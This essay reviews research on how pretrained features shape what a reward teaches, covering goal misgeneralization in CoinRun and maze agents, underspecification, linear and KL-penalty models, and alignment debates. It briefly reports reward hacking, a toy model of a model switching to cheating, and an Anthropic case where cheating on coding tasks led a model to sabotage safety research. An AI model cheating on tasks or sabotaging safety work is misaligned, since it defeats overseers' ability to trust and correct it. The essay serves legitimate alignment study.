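# Do pretrained representations determine how a later reward signal generalizes?

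## Why a reward signal leaves the learned goal open

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by letting it act, giving it a numerical reward for what it achieves, and changing it so that it earns more. The reward depends only on what happens, and two quite different goals can make the same things happen. In CoinRun, a simple video game that researchers use to test such agents, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only reward in the game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they later put the coin in other places, the agents mostly ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

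The reward did not favour "go right" over "get the coin", so something else determined which goal the agents learned. These agents started with random weights, but most large AI systems now begin reward training with a network that has already learned a great deal from text or images. If the reward fits more than one goal, that earlier learning might determine which one the system learns, and someone who examined the network before reward training might be able to predict it.

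### The basic terms

A *policy* is the agent's rule for turning what it observes into an action. The *value* of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at each step, E is the average over random outcomes, and γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.99, a coin that gives a reward of 10 and is 20 steps away has a value of about 8.2. Langosco and colleagues used a common agent design in which an actor holds the policy, and a critic estimates value and guides the actor's training.

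A neural network computes internal features of its input and uses them to produce its outputs. These features are its *representation*. *Pretraining* is any training the network gets before it receives rewards for the task, usually training to predict text or images. *Fine-tuning* is any later training, whether on examples, preferences or rewards.

Researchers test what a representation contains by training a *probe*, a small model that tries to read a given property, such as "there is a coin on the screen", from the network's internal features alone. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) notes that this method has drawn extensive criticism. One problem is that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may still make its decisions without it.

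Behaviour is *in-distribution* when it occurs in situations from the same source as the training situations. A CoinRun level the agent has never seen is still in-distribution if the same generator made it and the coin is at the end. A level with the coin in the middle is *out of distribution* because it differs systematically from the training levels.

### Four kinds of situation

The coin is the *target feature*, because the reward is meant to track it, and the right-hand end of the level is the *proxy*. Each can be present or absent.

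| Situation | Coin | Right-hand end | Reward | In the original training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | yes | yes | 10 | yes |
| Neither | no | no | 0 | yes |
| Target only | yes | no | 10 | no |
| Proxy only | no | yes | 0 | no |

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) uses this split to study language models that learn to classify sentences. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) applies it to reward training. In one of its tasks, the model continues a film review that begins with a rating out of ten. Training rewards a positive continuation if the rating is above six and a negative one otherwise. The rating is the target, and the proxy is the word "review", which in the ambiguous version of training appears exactly when the rating is above six.

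Training cases that show both features or neither are not enough to single out one rule. There are sixteen possible rules that give a yes-or-no answer based on two yes-or-no features. Four of them answer yes to "both" and no to "neither": those that say yes to the coin, to the right-hand end, to either one, or only to the two together. All four get every training case right, so any score computed from those cases is the same for all of them, and adding more cases of the same kind would not change that.

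Training cases in which the proxy occurs without the target can rule out some goals. If the agent reaches the end of a level, finds no coin and earns nothing, the rules "follow the right-hand end" and "follow either one" predict the reward incorrectly. Both research groups call such cases *contrary evidence* and measure it as the share of training examples in which the proxy occurs alone. This evidence can't distinguish "follow the coin" from "respond only when the two occur together", because those rules differ only in target-only cases. Cruz and colleagues kept target-only cases for testing, and most of their tasks gave mixed results on them even when training contained a good deal of contrary evidence. They suggest that the model may have learned to treat the kinds of training prompt separately. A model that has stopped following the proxy has therefore not necessarily learned the intended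 goal.

Unlike the CoinRun case, real training usually includes a few situations that separate the goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when there are too few to rule out a policy that pursues the proxy. Rewards are scaled so that the total an agent can earn in a level lies between 0 and 1, and α is the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can lower the score under the true goal. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on these levels and nothing on the others, so its average score is at most α below the best policy's. Training never reaches the exact optimum. If it stops within ε of the best score, and α is no larger than ε, it may return the proxy-pursuing policy.

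A policy that looked nearly perfect in training can do much worse afterward. Suppose that after training a share β of levels separates the goals, and that in each of them pursuing the proxy can reduce the reward by more than C. The policy then falls short by more than β × C. With β at 0.9 and C at 0.5, the shortfall is more than 0.45 out of a possible 1. The theorem establishes only that this can happen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately left out *inductive bias*, a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Pretrained features would influence the learned goal through this bias.

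### Underspecification

In machine learning, this problem is called *underspecification*. A training process is underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) first illustrates this with a simple model of an epidemic, in which early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Here β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. A β of 0.5 with five infectious days gives growth of 0.3 a day, and so does a β of 0.4 with ten. Pairs that fit the early data identically can predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart. The pair that the fitting procedure returns depends on the value of D it started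 from.

Large networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the initial connection strengths and the order of the data. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test images, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, but on heavily pixelated images the standard deviation was 2.4 points.

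In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times on the same text, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between the models' choices and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The task does not require this shortcut. Models that shared a pretraining run tended to give similar results, and the researchers conclude that pretraining alone can "bake in" more or less robustness. Five pretraining runs is a small sample, the fine-tuning used labelled examples rather than rewards, and nobody measured which internal features separated the five versions. Still, all five went through the same fine-tuning procedure, and the results depended on the pretraining run.

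Underspecification differs from a training signal that favours the proxy. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgeons' ink marks around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected some of the doctors' judgment, so the best possible predictor on that data would have used them. Rewards can also favour a proxy, and it can be hard to tell from outside whether a reward did so or merely left the goal underspecified. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a follow-up post by researchers who had collected such cases, discusses InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless but that would explain how to rob a grocery store. The people scoring its answers were told to put helpfulness first, and the model's developers guessed that some of them would have given such an answer a high score. What looks like a wrong goal learned from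 a correct reward may therefore be the result of a flawed reward.

### Losing the skill or keeping it for the wrong goal

An agent that does badly out of distribution may have lost its skill, or it may have kept the skill but use it to pursue a different goal, which is called *goal misgeneralization*. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in one agent, which had learned in training to follow an expert partner. When they flipped the agent's view, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that does the task wrongly, the agent followed it quite competently.

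Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to calculate whether an agent failed because it learned the wrong goal. They compare how probable the agent's recorded behavior is if it was pursuing some goal with how probable it is if it was following an arbitrary policy with no goal. If the agent earns little of the intended reward but the first assumption fits better, they conclude that it learned the wrong goal. They tested this on a small grid where the agent has to reach a particular square. For an agent that reliably walked to the square's old position, the negative log probability (lower means a better fit) was 14.1 with a goal and 30 without. For an agent that had memorized a route and got lost from a new starting point, the figures were 72 and 69, which gives a probability of about 7% that it was pursuing any goal. The method requires a list of every goal the agent might have, so it does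 not scale much beyond grids.

Most research on generalization in reinforcement learning concerns skill. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the field's aim as policies that work in unseen situations and do not overfit to their training levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test this. It drew training and test levels from the same distribution and found substantial overfitting when agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels. This test could not have revealed a wrong goal, because an agent that has learned to run right and an agent that has learned to get the coin score the same whenever the coin is at the end of the level.

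A wrong goal can be seen only in an agent competent enough to pursue it. Langosco and colleagues point out that agents trained in too little variety tend to memorize sequences of actions that fail as soon as conditions change. Even researchers who tried to produce goal misgeneralization often failed. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* describes an attempt to get a language model to invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. The model sometimes did, but the overall impression was that "it does weird stuff". So when a study reports only that better pretrained features raised an agent's success rate in new conditions, the features may have improved the agent's skill without changing its goal.

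### Three meanings of "determine"

The claim that pretrained features determine the learned goal can be read in at least three ways. On the *tie-breaker* reading, features determine the goal only where the reward leaves it open. On the *threshold* reading, they determine how much contrary evidence it takes to stop a model from pursuing the proxy. On the *fixed-outcome* reading, they determine the goal whatever the reward. An experiment could distinguish these readings by adding more and more cases where only the proxy is present to the reward training of several models with different pretraining. If features only break ties, the models should all learn the same goal after very few of these cases. If features set thresholds, the number of cases needed to change the goal should differ between models. If features fix the outcome, some models should never stop pursuing the proxy.

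The tie-breaker reading needs the least evidence. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports Hermann and Lampinen's finding that when two image features predict the label equally well, networks typically favour the one that was easier to read off with a simple weighted sum before training. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar effect for rewards, where learning can amplify whichever of two equally rewarded ways of completing a task the model already showed. But Hermann and Lampinen also found that networks sometimes relied on a *less* predictive feature because its relation to the label was simpler, which a pure tie-breaker cannot explain.

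Lovering and colleagues started from a similar puzzle. BERT, fine-tuned to classify whether one sentence implies another, predicts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer" because the words are the same. Yet the implication did not hold in 10% of the training examples with such overlap, and probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's representation with over 90% accuracy. They proposed that whether a model relies on the target feature (here, who did what to whom) or the proxy (word overlap) depends on *extractability*, how easily the model learns to detect a feature, which they measured in bits. The more extractable the target is relative to the proxy, the fewer examples that contradict the proxy the model should need. They add that their correlations do not establish cause, and that fine-tuning may fail to bring out a feature that pretraining has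 left too hard to extract.

That last possibility is close to the fixed-outcome reading, which is clearly true in one extreme case. If the representation contains no information about the coin and training cannot change it, no reward will teach the agent to seek coins. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* makes the closest current claim to this reading for networks that keep changing throughout training. It argues that a language model learns to simulate many human-like characters in pretraining, and that later training refines one of them, the assistant, without "fundamentally changing its nature".

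This does not fix the outcome, because later training strongly affects the character. In one of Anthropic's examples, training its model Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research. Anthropic is also unsure whether the account will hold as later training becomes longer and more intensive. *Physics of RL* gives a reason for doubt, though only from a toy mathematical model. In that model, a way of reasoning that is very rare before reward training can still dominate afterwards if the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training must be.

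## Theory: how existing features bias what a reward teaches

A model with two features and two adjustable weights is enough to show how existing features can settle what a reward leaves open. Suppose a pretrained network represents the coin with strength a and the right-hand end of the level with strength b. A larger number means that the feature has a larger effect on the network's internal activity. Let t be 1 when the coin is present and 0 when it is absent, and let s do the same for the right-hand end. A *linear reader* predicts the reward, rescaled to 1 or 0, as a weighted sum with no constant term:

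prediction = w₁·(a·t) + w₂·(b·s)

The pretrained network stays fixed, so training can change only w₁ and w₂.

### How the target and the proxy share the credit

Training starts with both weights at zero and uses *gradient descent*, which repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the squared error. In ambiguous training, t always equals s. When both are 0, the prediction is 0 whatever the weights are, so those cases don't change the weights. When both are 1, the prediction is correct if a·w₁ + b·w₂ = 1, which infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy.

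Each step changes a weight in proportion to the strength of its feature. The two weights therefore grow in the ratio a to b, and they stop at

w₁ = a/(a² + b²) and w₂ = b/(a² + b²)

This pair is the *minimum-norm solution*, meaning it has the smallest w₁² + w₂² of all the pairs that fit. A strong feature needs only a small weight to produce a given prediction, so keeping the weights small means relying mostly on strong features.

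For a new case with only the coin, the reader predicts a²/(a² + b²). For one with only the right-hand end, it predicts b²/(a² + b²). If a is 1/3 and b is 1, these predictions are 0.1 and 0.9, because squaring turns a threefold difference in strength into a ninefold difference in influence. An agent that had to choose between a coin in one direction and the empty end of the level in the other would go to the end, although no reward had ever favoured the end over the coin.

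*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) uses the minimum-norm solution in the same way to study *spurious features*, as proxies are usually called in research on classifiers. In one example, a model without the spurious feature fits the data by putting a weight of 2 on a relevant input. With the spurious feature, the model can fit the same data with smaller weights overall, so it uses that feature too.

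This result matches the tie-breaker reading, except that the tie ends in a 90–10 split rather than an outright win. It also means anyone who knew a and b before reward training could predict the split. Extractability, which Cruz and colleagues related to reward training, is one attempt to measure something like this relative strength in real networks.

### Adding cases where the proxy fails

Now suppose a small share p of the training examples are contrary evidence, in which the proxy is present, the coin is absent and the reward is 0. The weights must then satisfy both b·w₂ = 0 and a·w₁ + b·w₂ = 1. The only solution is w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 1/a, so the reader uses the coin alone, whatever the strengths a and b. It also responds correctly when the coin appears without the proxy, even though it saw no such cases in training. This is because it can only add the two signals, so it can't learn the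 rule "respond only when the two occur together". A real network isn't limited to adding the signals, so it could learn that rule.

The strengths still determine how long this takes. Gradient descent soon fits the common cases and reaches the 0.1 and 0.9 split. It then has to move influence from the proxy to the coin while keeping their sum at 1, and only the contrary examples push in that direction. The speed of learning in each direction is an eigenvalue of the matrix of average products of the two signals. If a share q of the examples contains both features, the two eigenvalues multiply to p·q·a²b² and, for small p, add up to about q·(a² + b²). The smaller one is therefore about

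p·a²b²/(a² + b²)

This is 0.1p when a = 1/3 and b = 1, and 0.5p when a = b = 1. If 1% of examples are contrary and the step size is 0.1, bringing the proxy-only score down to 0.1 takes about 22,000 steps with the faint coin feature and about 3,200 when the two features are equally strong.

With unlimited training, then, the features only decide between solutions that fit the reward equally well. But training always stops at some point, so the threshold reading fits better, because a model with a faint target feature needs more contrary examples or more steps. The fixed-outcome reading holds only if a is zero, in which case the rate is zero too.

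Classifiers trained to output probabilities show a similar slowdown. *Complexity Matters* (2024) considers data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label in a share λ of examples. It finds that once a network has learned that feature, it learns the intended one at 4λ(1 − λ) times the normal speed, which is about 4% at λ = 0.99. The network already predicts most examples well, so those examples produce little error to learn from.

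Other results concern which feature a network learns first. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a network initially learns the spurious feature faster than the intended one if the spurious feature's strength, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds the intended feature's strength. Here α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. If α is 0.9, the spurious feature has to be more than 1.25 times as strong. This is a form of *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves that early in training a network's output can depend almost entirely on a spurious feature that is less noisy than the intended one, even though the intended one predicts the label better.

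A large network can also deal with contrary examples by memorizing them. Suppose each of n contrary examples has some unique detail, represented with strength 1, to which the reader can attach a weight. The reader can then go on using the proxy and cancel its prediction in those n cases only. If the ordinary examples are too numerous to memorize, the minimum-norm solution gives a new proxy-only case a score of

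(1/a²) / (1/a² + 1/b² + n)

With the faint coin feature this is 9/(10 + n), so it takes 80 contrary examples to bring the score down to 0.1. With equally strong features it takes eight. These are final values, so when a network can memorize, the strength of the features determines how many contrary examples are needed, however long it trains. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) makes a similar comparison for classifiers with far more parameters than examples, bounding how large the weights must be if the model relies on the spurious feature and if it relies on the intended one.

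### When training changes the features too

So far the features have stayed fixed while the reader learned, which theorists call the *lazy* regime. In the *rich* or *feature-learning* regime, training also reshapes the representation to suit the task. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyzes both regimes in a very simple network. Each input feature passes through one hidden weight and one output weight, and its influence on the prediction is the product of those weights. The network learns a pretraining task, the researchers reset its output weights, and it then learns a second task.

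Anguita and colleagues found that the outcome depends on how large the weights are in different layers when training begins. In one limit, fine-tuning is lazy but depends on pretraining. It picks the solution with the smallest sum, over features, of each feature's squared new influence divided by the size of its pretrained influence. This is the same as the two-feature calculation, with the pretrained influences in place of a² and b². In another limit, large starting weights outweigh what pretraining taught, and fine-tuning treats all features alike. A rich limit favours solutions with few features, whether or not pretraining used them. Between these extremes, a network can reuse old features and still refine them, but they prove that it can't have the full benefit of both.

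Suppose the strengths in the coin example start at a and b and change during training along with the weights, which start at zero. The coin's strength is then a·cosh θ and its weight is a·sinh θ, where θ grows during training. In ambiguous training, θ is the same for the proxy. The coin's influence is therefore (a²/2)·sinh 2θ and the proxy's is (b²/2)·sinh 2θ. Their ratio never changes, so the result is still 0.1 for the coin and 0.9 for the proxy.

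But contrary evidence works much faster than it did with fixed features. As the network begins to use the coin, the coin's feature gets stronger, which speeds up further learning. The rate rises from about 0.2p at the start of the slow phase to about 0.67p at the end, whereas with fixed features it stayed at 0.1p. In the example with 1% contrary cases, the faint coin feature now needs about 4,000 steps instead of 22,000, and equally strong features need about 2,300 instead of 3,200. In this model, feature learning preserves pretraining's effect on ties but removes most of its effect on how much contrary evidence is needed.

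Researchers have not settled which regime describes the fine-tuning of large networks. Some theory treats fine-tuning as lazy, but Anguita and colleagues shifted a real image classifier's regime by changing its starting weights. They pretrained it on 98 classes of images and fine-tuned it on two others. Scaling down the early layers' weights before pretraining improved the results. The final layer's representation also became more compact while staying aligned with the pretrained one, as their theory predicts for a network that both reuses and refines features. They did not control how much the tasks' features overlapped, and no experiment tested whether the network would learn a target or a proxy.

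Measurements on language models suggest that reward training changes their weights in limited ways. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports, for 13 models and 10 training algorithms, that the simplest component of the weight change, a single pattern per weight matrix, recovers over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. That component also grows linearly during training. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, a post summarizing several such results, reports that reinforcement learning rotated the main directions of the weights by about 5 degrees, compared with about 50 for training on examples. These results fit the idea that reward training mostly uses existing features, but they don't prove that the features stay fixed, because a small change to the weights can greatly strengthen one feature, as happens with the coin's feature in the calculation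 above.

### A penalty for leaving the base model

Reward training of language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the *base model*, the model as it was before this training. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the base model's probability of giving response y, π(y) the trained model's probability and R(y) the reward. Training then maximizes

Σ π(y)·R(y) − (1/β)·Σ π(y)·ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

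The second sum is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the trained probabilities have moved from the base ones. A larger β means a weaker penalty. To find the maximum, differentiate with respect to each π(y), with a multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1:

R(y) − (1/β)·(ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives the base probability times exp(β·R(y)), divided by a constant. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to control theory of the 2000s and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

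The constant cancels when one compares two responses, which leaves

new odds = base odds × exp(β × difference in reward)

If the base model produces one behaviour nine times as often as another and both earn the same reward, the odds stay at 9 to 1 however long training continues. If the rarer behaviour earns more, it becomes the more common one once β times its advantage exceeds ln 9, or about 2.2. With β at 10, an advantage of 0.1 reduces the odds to about 3.3 to 1, and an advantage of 0.3 makes the initially rarer behaviour more common by about 2.2 to 1. The required advantage grows only with the logarithm of the odds, so even a very large initial imbalance is not much harder to reverse. At a million to one, β times the advantage has to exceed about 13.8.

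Without the penalty, reward training changes the balance between equally rewarded behaviours. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, modelled a language model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies and let reward training adjust the weights. They proved that every policy earning less than the maximum eventually disappears. Among policies that tie for the maximum, the one that starts with more weight gains an ever larger lead, because the update to each policy depends on how often the model uses it as well as on its reward. Chance also matters when training uses small samples. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* simulated runs that started with two equally likely, equally rewarded behaviours. The runs ended with very different mixtures, depending on which behaviour each happened to sample early.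 In such cases, examining the model beforehand could at best give the probability of each outcome.

The formula for the penalized optimum constrains only the answers to prompts used in training, because other prompts contribute nothing to the total being maximized. A model that stored a separate answer for every prompt would keep its base behaviour on new ones. But a network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training also changes its answers to new prompts, in ways that depend on which features they share with the training prompts.

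Barzdukas and colleagues produced an extreme case with Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google. They first trained it to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The questions were identical apart from the label. They then rewarded the model for correct answers, using only A questions. The model settled on Alice, and its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. The researchers had built in the link between the two sets, so this shows only that reward training can have such an effect on prompts it never uses.

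The penalty compares outputs, and in CoinRun's original levels "get the coin" and "go right" can lead to exactly the same actions. When they do, switching from one goal to the other would change neither the reward nor the penalty. The 9-to-1 result therefore applies to goals only if they show up in what the model outputs during training, for instance in its written reasoning.

### Three positions on where goals come from

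AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, disagree about which of these effects will matter most in more capable systems.

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* treats reward as a reinforcer that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's computations at those moments are about trash, so training strengthens the ones that recognize trash and pick it up. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reward, but by then its behaviour is organized around trash. Turner argues that it would even have a reason not to press the button itself, because that would change its goals and it would put away less trash.

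Turner thinks that an agent's goals form from the concepts it is using when the reward arrives. For example, someone who already runs away from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals in general. He relates this to the *neural tangent kernel*, a mathematical description of which behaviours a network learns fastest. For the linear reader above, the two learning rates are the eigenvalues of that kernel.

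The essay mainly argued against the idea that agents will come to want reward itself. Turner noted that he had not analysed agents that begin as pretrained language models. Such a model has been trained on text about reward before it receives any, so by his own reasoning training could reinforce thoughts about reward from the start, and he has since accepted this. Pretraining on human text may also supply better concepts. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that because models must understand ideas such as honesty and helpfulness very early, those ideas are more likely to shape their motivations. It concedes that a system can understand a concept without caring about it.

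A rival view puts more weight on selection. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that a pattern of thought gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that training rewards. If the reward has flaws, a motivation that exploits them earns more reward than the intended one, even if the model understood the intended one well at the start. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a case where honest work solves 80% of tasks and cheating always earns full reward. If cheating is rare at first, the simulated model learns to work honestly, but it switches to cheating with enough further training.

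On this account, a model's starting point still matters. The essay compares its method to Bayesian reasoning, with selection acting on *priors*, the tendencies a model would have without selection. The penalized optimum has the same form, since it multiplies a starting probability by a factor that depends on reward. According to the essay, pretraining strongly influences current language models, partly because many never try the cheats that would be rewarded, but this influence should shrink as developers optimize behaviour harder.

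Selection can't change how common a trait is if the trait never appears in sampled behaviour. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks traits that the reward doesn't score, using the Price equation, which biologists use to relate a trait's spread to its link with reproductive success. In its simulation, traits become more common if they tend to accompany rewarded behaviour and rarer if they accompany poorly rewarded behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a sequel to the selection essay, notes that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motivations.

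A third group of arguments appeals to simplicity. Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed an influential version in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They consider a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. Its objective may match the rewarded one only on the training data. If training favours algorithms that are short to describe or quick to run, it can favour a proxy over the intended objective because the proxy is easier to specify.

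*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a later post, describes this in terms of the space of all possible weights. A goal that takes fewer weights to specify leaves more of them free to vary, so it occupies a larger region, and training is more likely to end up there. Training would then be more likely to produce "go to the end of the level" than "pick up the coin and go to the end". The post does not test this. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. The slow direction in the two-feature calculation somewhat supports this, since a goal that fits all the data can take very long to reach.

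Whether pretraining affects a goal's simplicity depends on how simplicity is defined. If it is a property of the goal itself, such as the length of the shortest program that describes it, pretraining doesn't affect it. If it is the size of the change a particular network needs, a goal is simple when the network already represents it well, and the argument becomes the same as Turner's. The selection essay notes that discussions of simplicity usually consider the goal alone, not the whole configuration of weights that produces the behaviour. The second definition applies in the two-feature calculation, because the change needed to rely on the coin has size 1/a².

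The positions overlap, but they make different predictions in two situations.

| Position | Two goals earn the same, and the models had different pretraining | A rarely pursued goal earns more, and training is long and varied |
|---|---|---|
| Reward reinforces existing concepts | The models learn different goals | Goals formed early can persist |
| Training selects what earns reward | The models can learn different goals | The better-paid goal wins if the model ever tries it |
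| Simplicity favours certain goals | Both models learn the simpler goal | The simplest of the best-paid goals wins |

The original CoinRun result doesn't show whether the network learned "go right" because that goal is simpler or because the network found it easier to detect. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need pretraining that makes the more complicated goal the easier one to detect.

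## Agents trained from scratch: which proxy they learn without pretraining

The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had no pretraining, so their preference for the end of the level must have come from the network's architecture, the training levels or chance. Any claim about pretraining needs agents like these as a comparison, because a pretrained agent that follows a proxy may be doing so for the same reasons.

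### Three games and four proxies

Langosco and colleagues adapted their tests from Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels. Each agent saw only the pixels on the screen, and most trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of CoinRun training levels made agents miss it much less often in later tests, and larger shares helped more. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than the rate calculated for an agent that couldn't see it, so the coin may have had a little influence on them.

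The second game was a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then varied the cheese's position within a square region in that corner, using regions from 1 to 16 squares wide. Agents trained with wider regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because going to the exact corner is no longer a reliable way to find the cheese once its position varies.

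Another version of the maze removed location as a clue. The agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, and the reward never favoured colour over shape. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

In the last game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed what it had already collected. Langosco and colleagues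 suggest that agents may learn the proxy of collecting keys because they achieve it more often than the real goal of opening chests, which gives them more to learn from.

### One network, two proxies

The CoinRun agent's actor and critic learned different proxies. The actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to value being next to the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through in all 114 cases in which it got there.

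The agent's actor and critic shared an image-processing network and learned from the same levels and rewards, but they came to rely on different features. They differed in their task, since the critic learns to predict reward and the actor learns to choose actions. This counts against a strong form of the idea that a representation determines the goal. Someone who examined the shared features could have listed possible proxies, but to predict which one each part would use, they would also have needed to know how that part learned from the features.

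### Colour, shape and the random seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents for *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* and found a more specific explanation for the yellow gem preference than a general bias towards colour. They first noticed a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks its picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. The original agent had therefore often chosen the gem when it couldn't see the line.

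They built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes, no dead ends and objects that were always visible. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each one on the same 1,000 new levels. Most agents remained competent and strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow gem and a green line, many went for the line while others still went for the gem.

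The agents receive each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either grid, and nothing in the task favours one over the other. An agent that relies on the red grid can detect a yellow gem but not a green line, so it goes to the gem and appears to be choosing by colour. An agent that relies on the green grid can detect both objects, and the green line has the familiar shape.

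To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds. About half preferred a red line to a green line, and the rest preferred the green. The strength of this preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly the agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The researchers had expected a closer relationship. They also could not explain the results for another 100 agents, which had trained to reach a red line on a black background. These agents again split roughly evenly when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem. Both objects show up in the red grid, so a choice between grids can't explain the split.

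The backgrounds of the training levels also affected which proxy most agents learned, even though they have nothing to do with the task. With the game's usual textured backgrounds, very few agents preferred the red line to the yellow gem, but with black backgrounds the results for red and green lines were much more alike. The textures contain more of some colours than others, which probably makes objects easier to detect in one grid than in another.

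Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, then gave each one 11 different choices between two objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than an agent moving at random when both objects were lines of a single pure colour. A developer who trained only a handful of agents would probably see neither behaviour. The seed set both the initial weights and the training levels, so the experiment can't show which of the two made an agent unusual. No one examined the untrained networks to see whether they could be used to predict the eventual preference.

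### When shape matters more, and when earlier training decides

More recent agents showed the opposite bias. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then had each agent choose between the objects in 276 different pairs, 100 times per pair. Each agent's choices were fairly consistent. When the researchers scored the objects using three-quarters of an agent's comparisons, the scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in about 90% of the rest.

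On average, shape influenced these choices more than colour, but the result depended on the particular shape and colour. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects, and diamonds had only a small influence on its choices. Black, also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of any colour or shape used in training.

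The results may differ from those of the original experiment largely because shapes were easier to see. Brown and Young's agents saw each object as a square of 16 × 16 pixels, while in the largest of the original mazes an object took up between one and four coloured pixels, too few to show much shape. The network architectures also differed. Neither result shows that agents in general prefer colour or shape.

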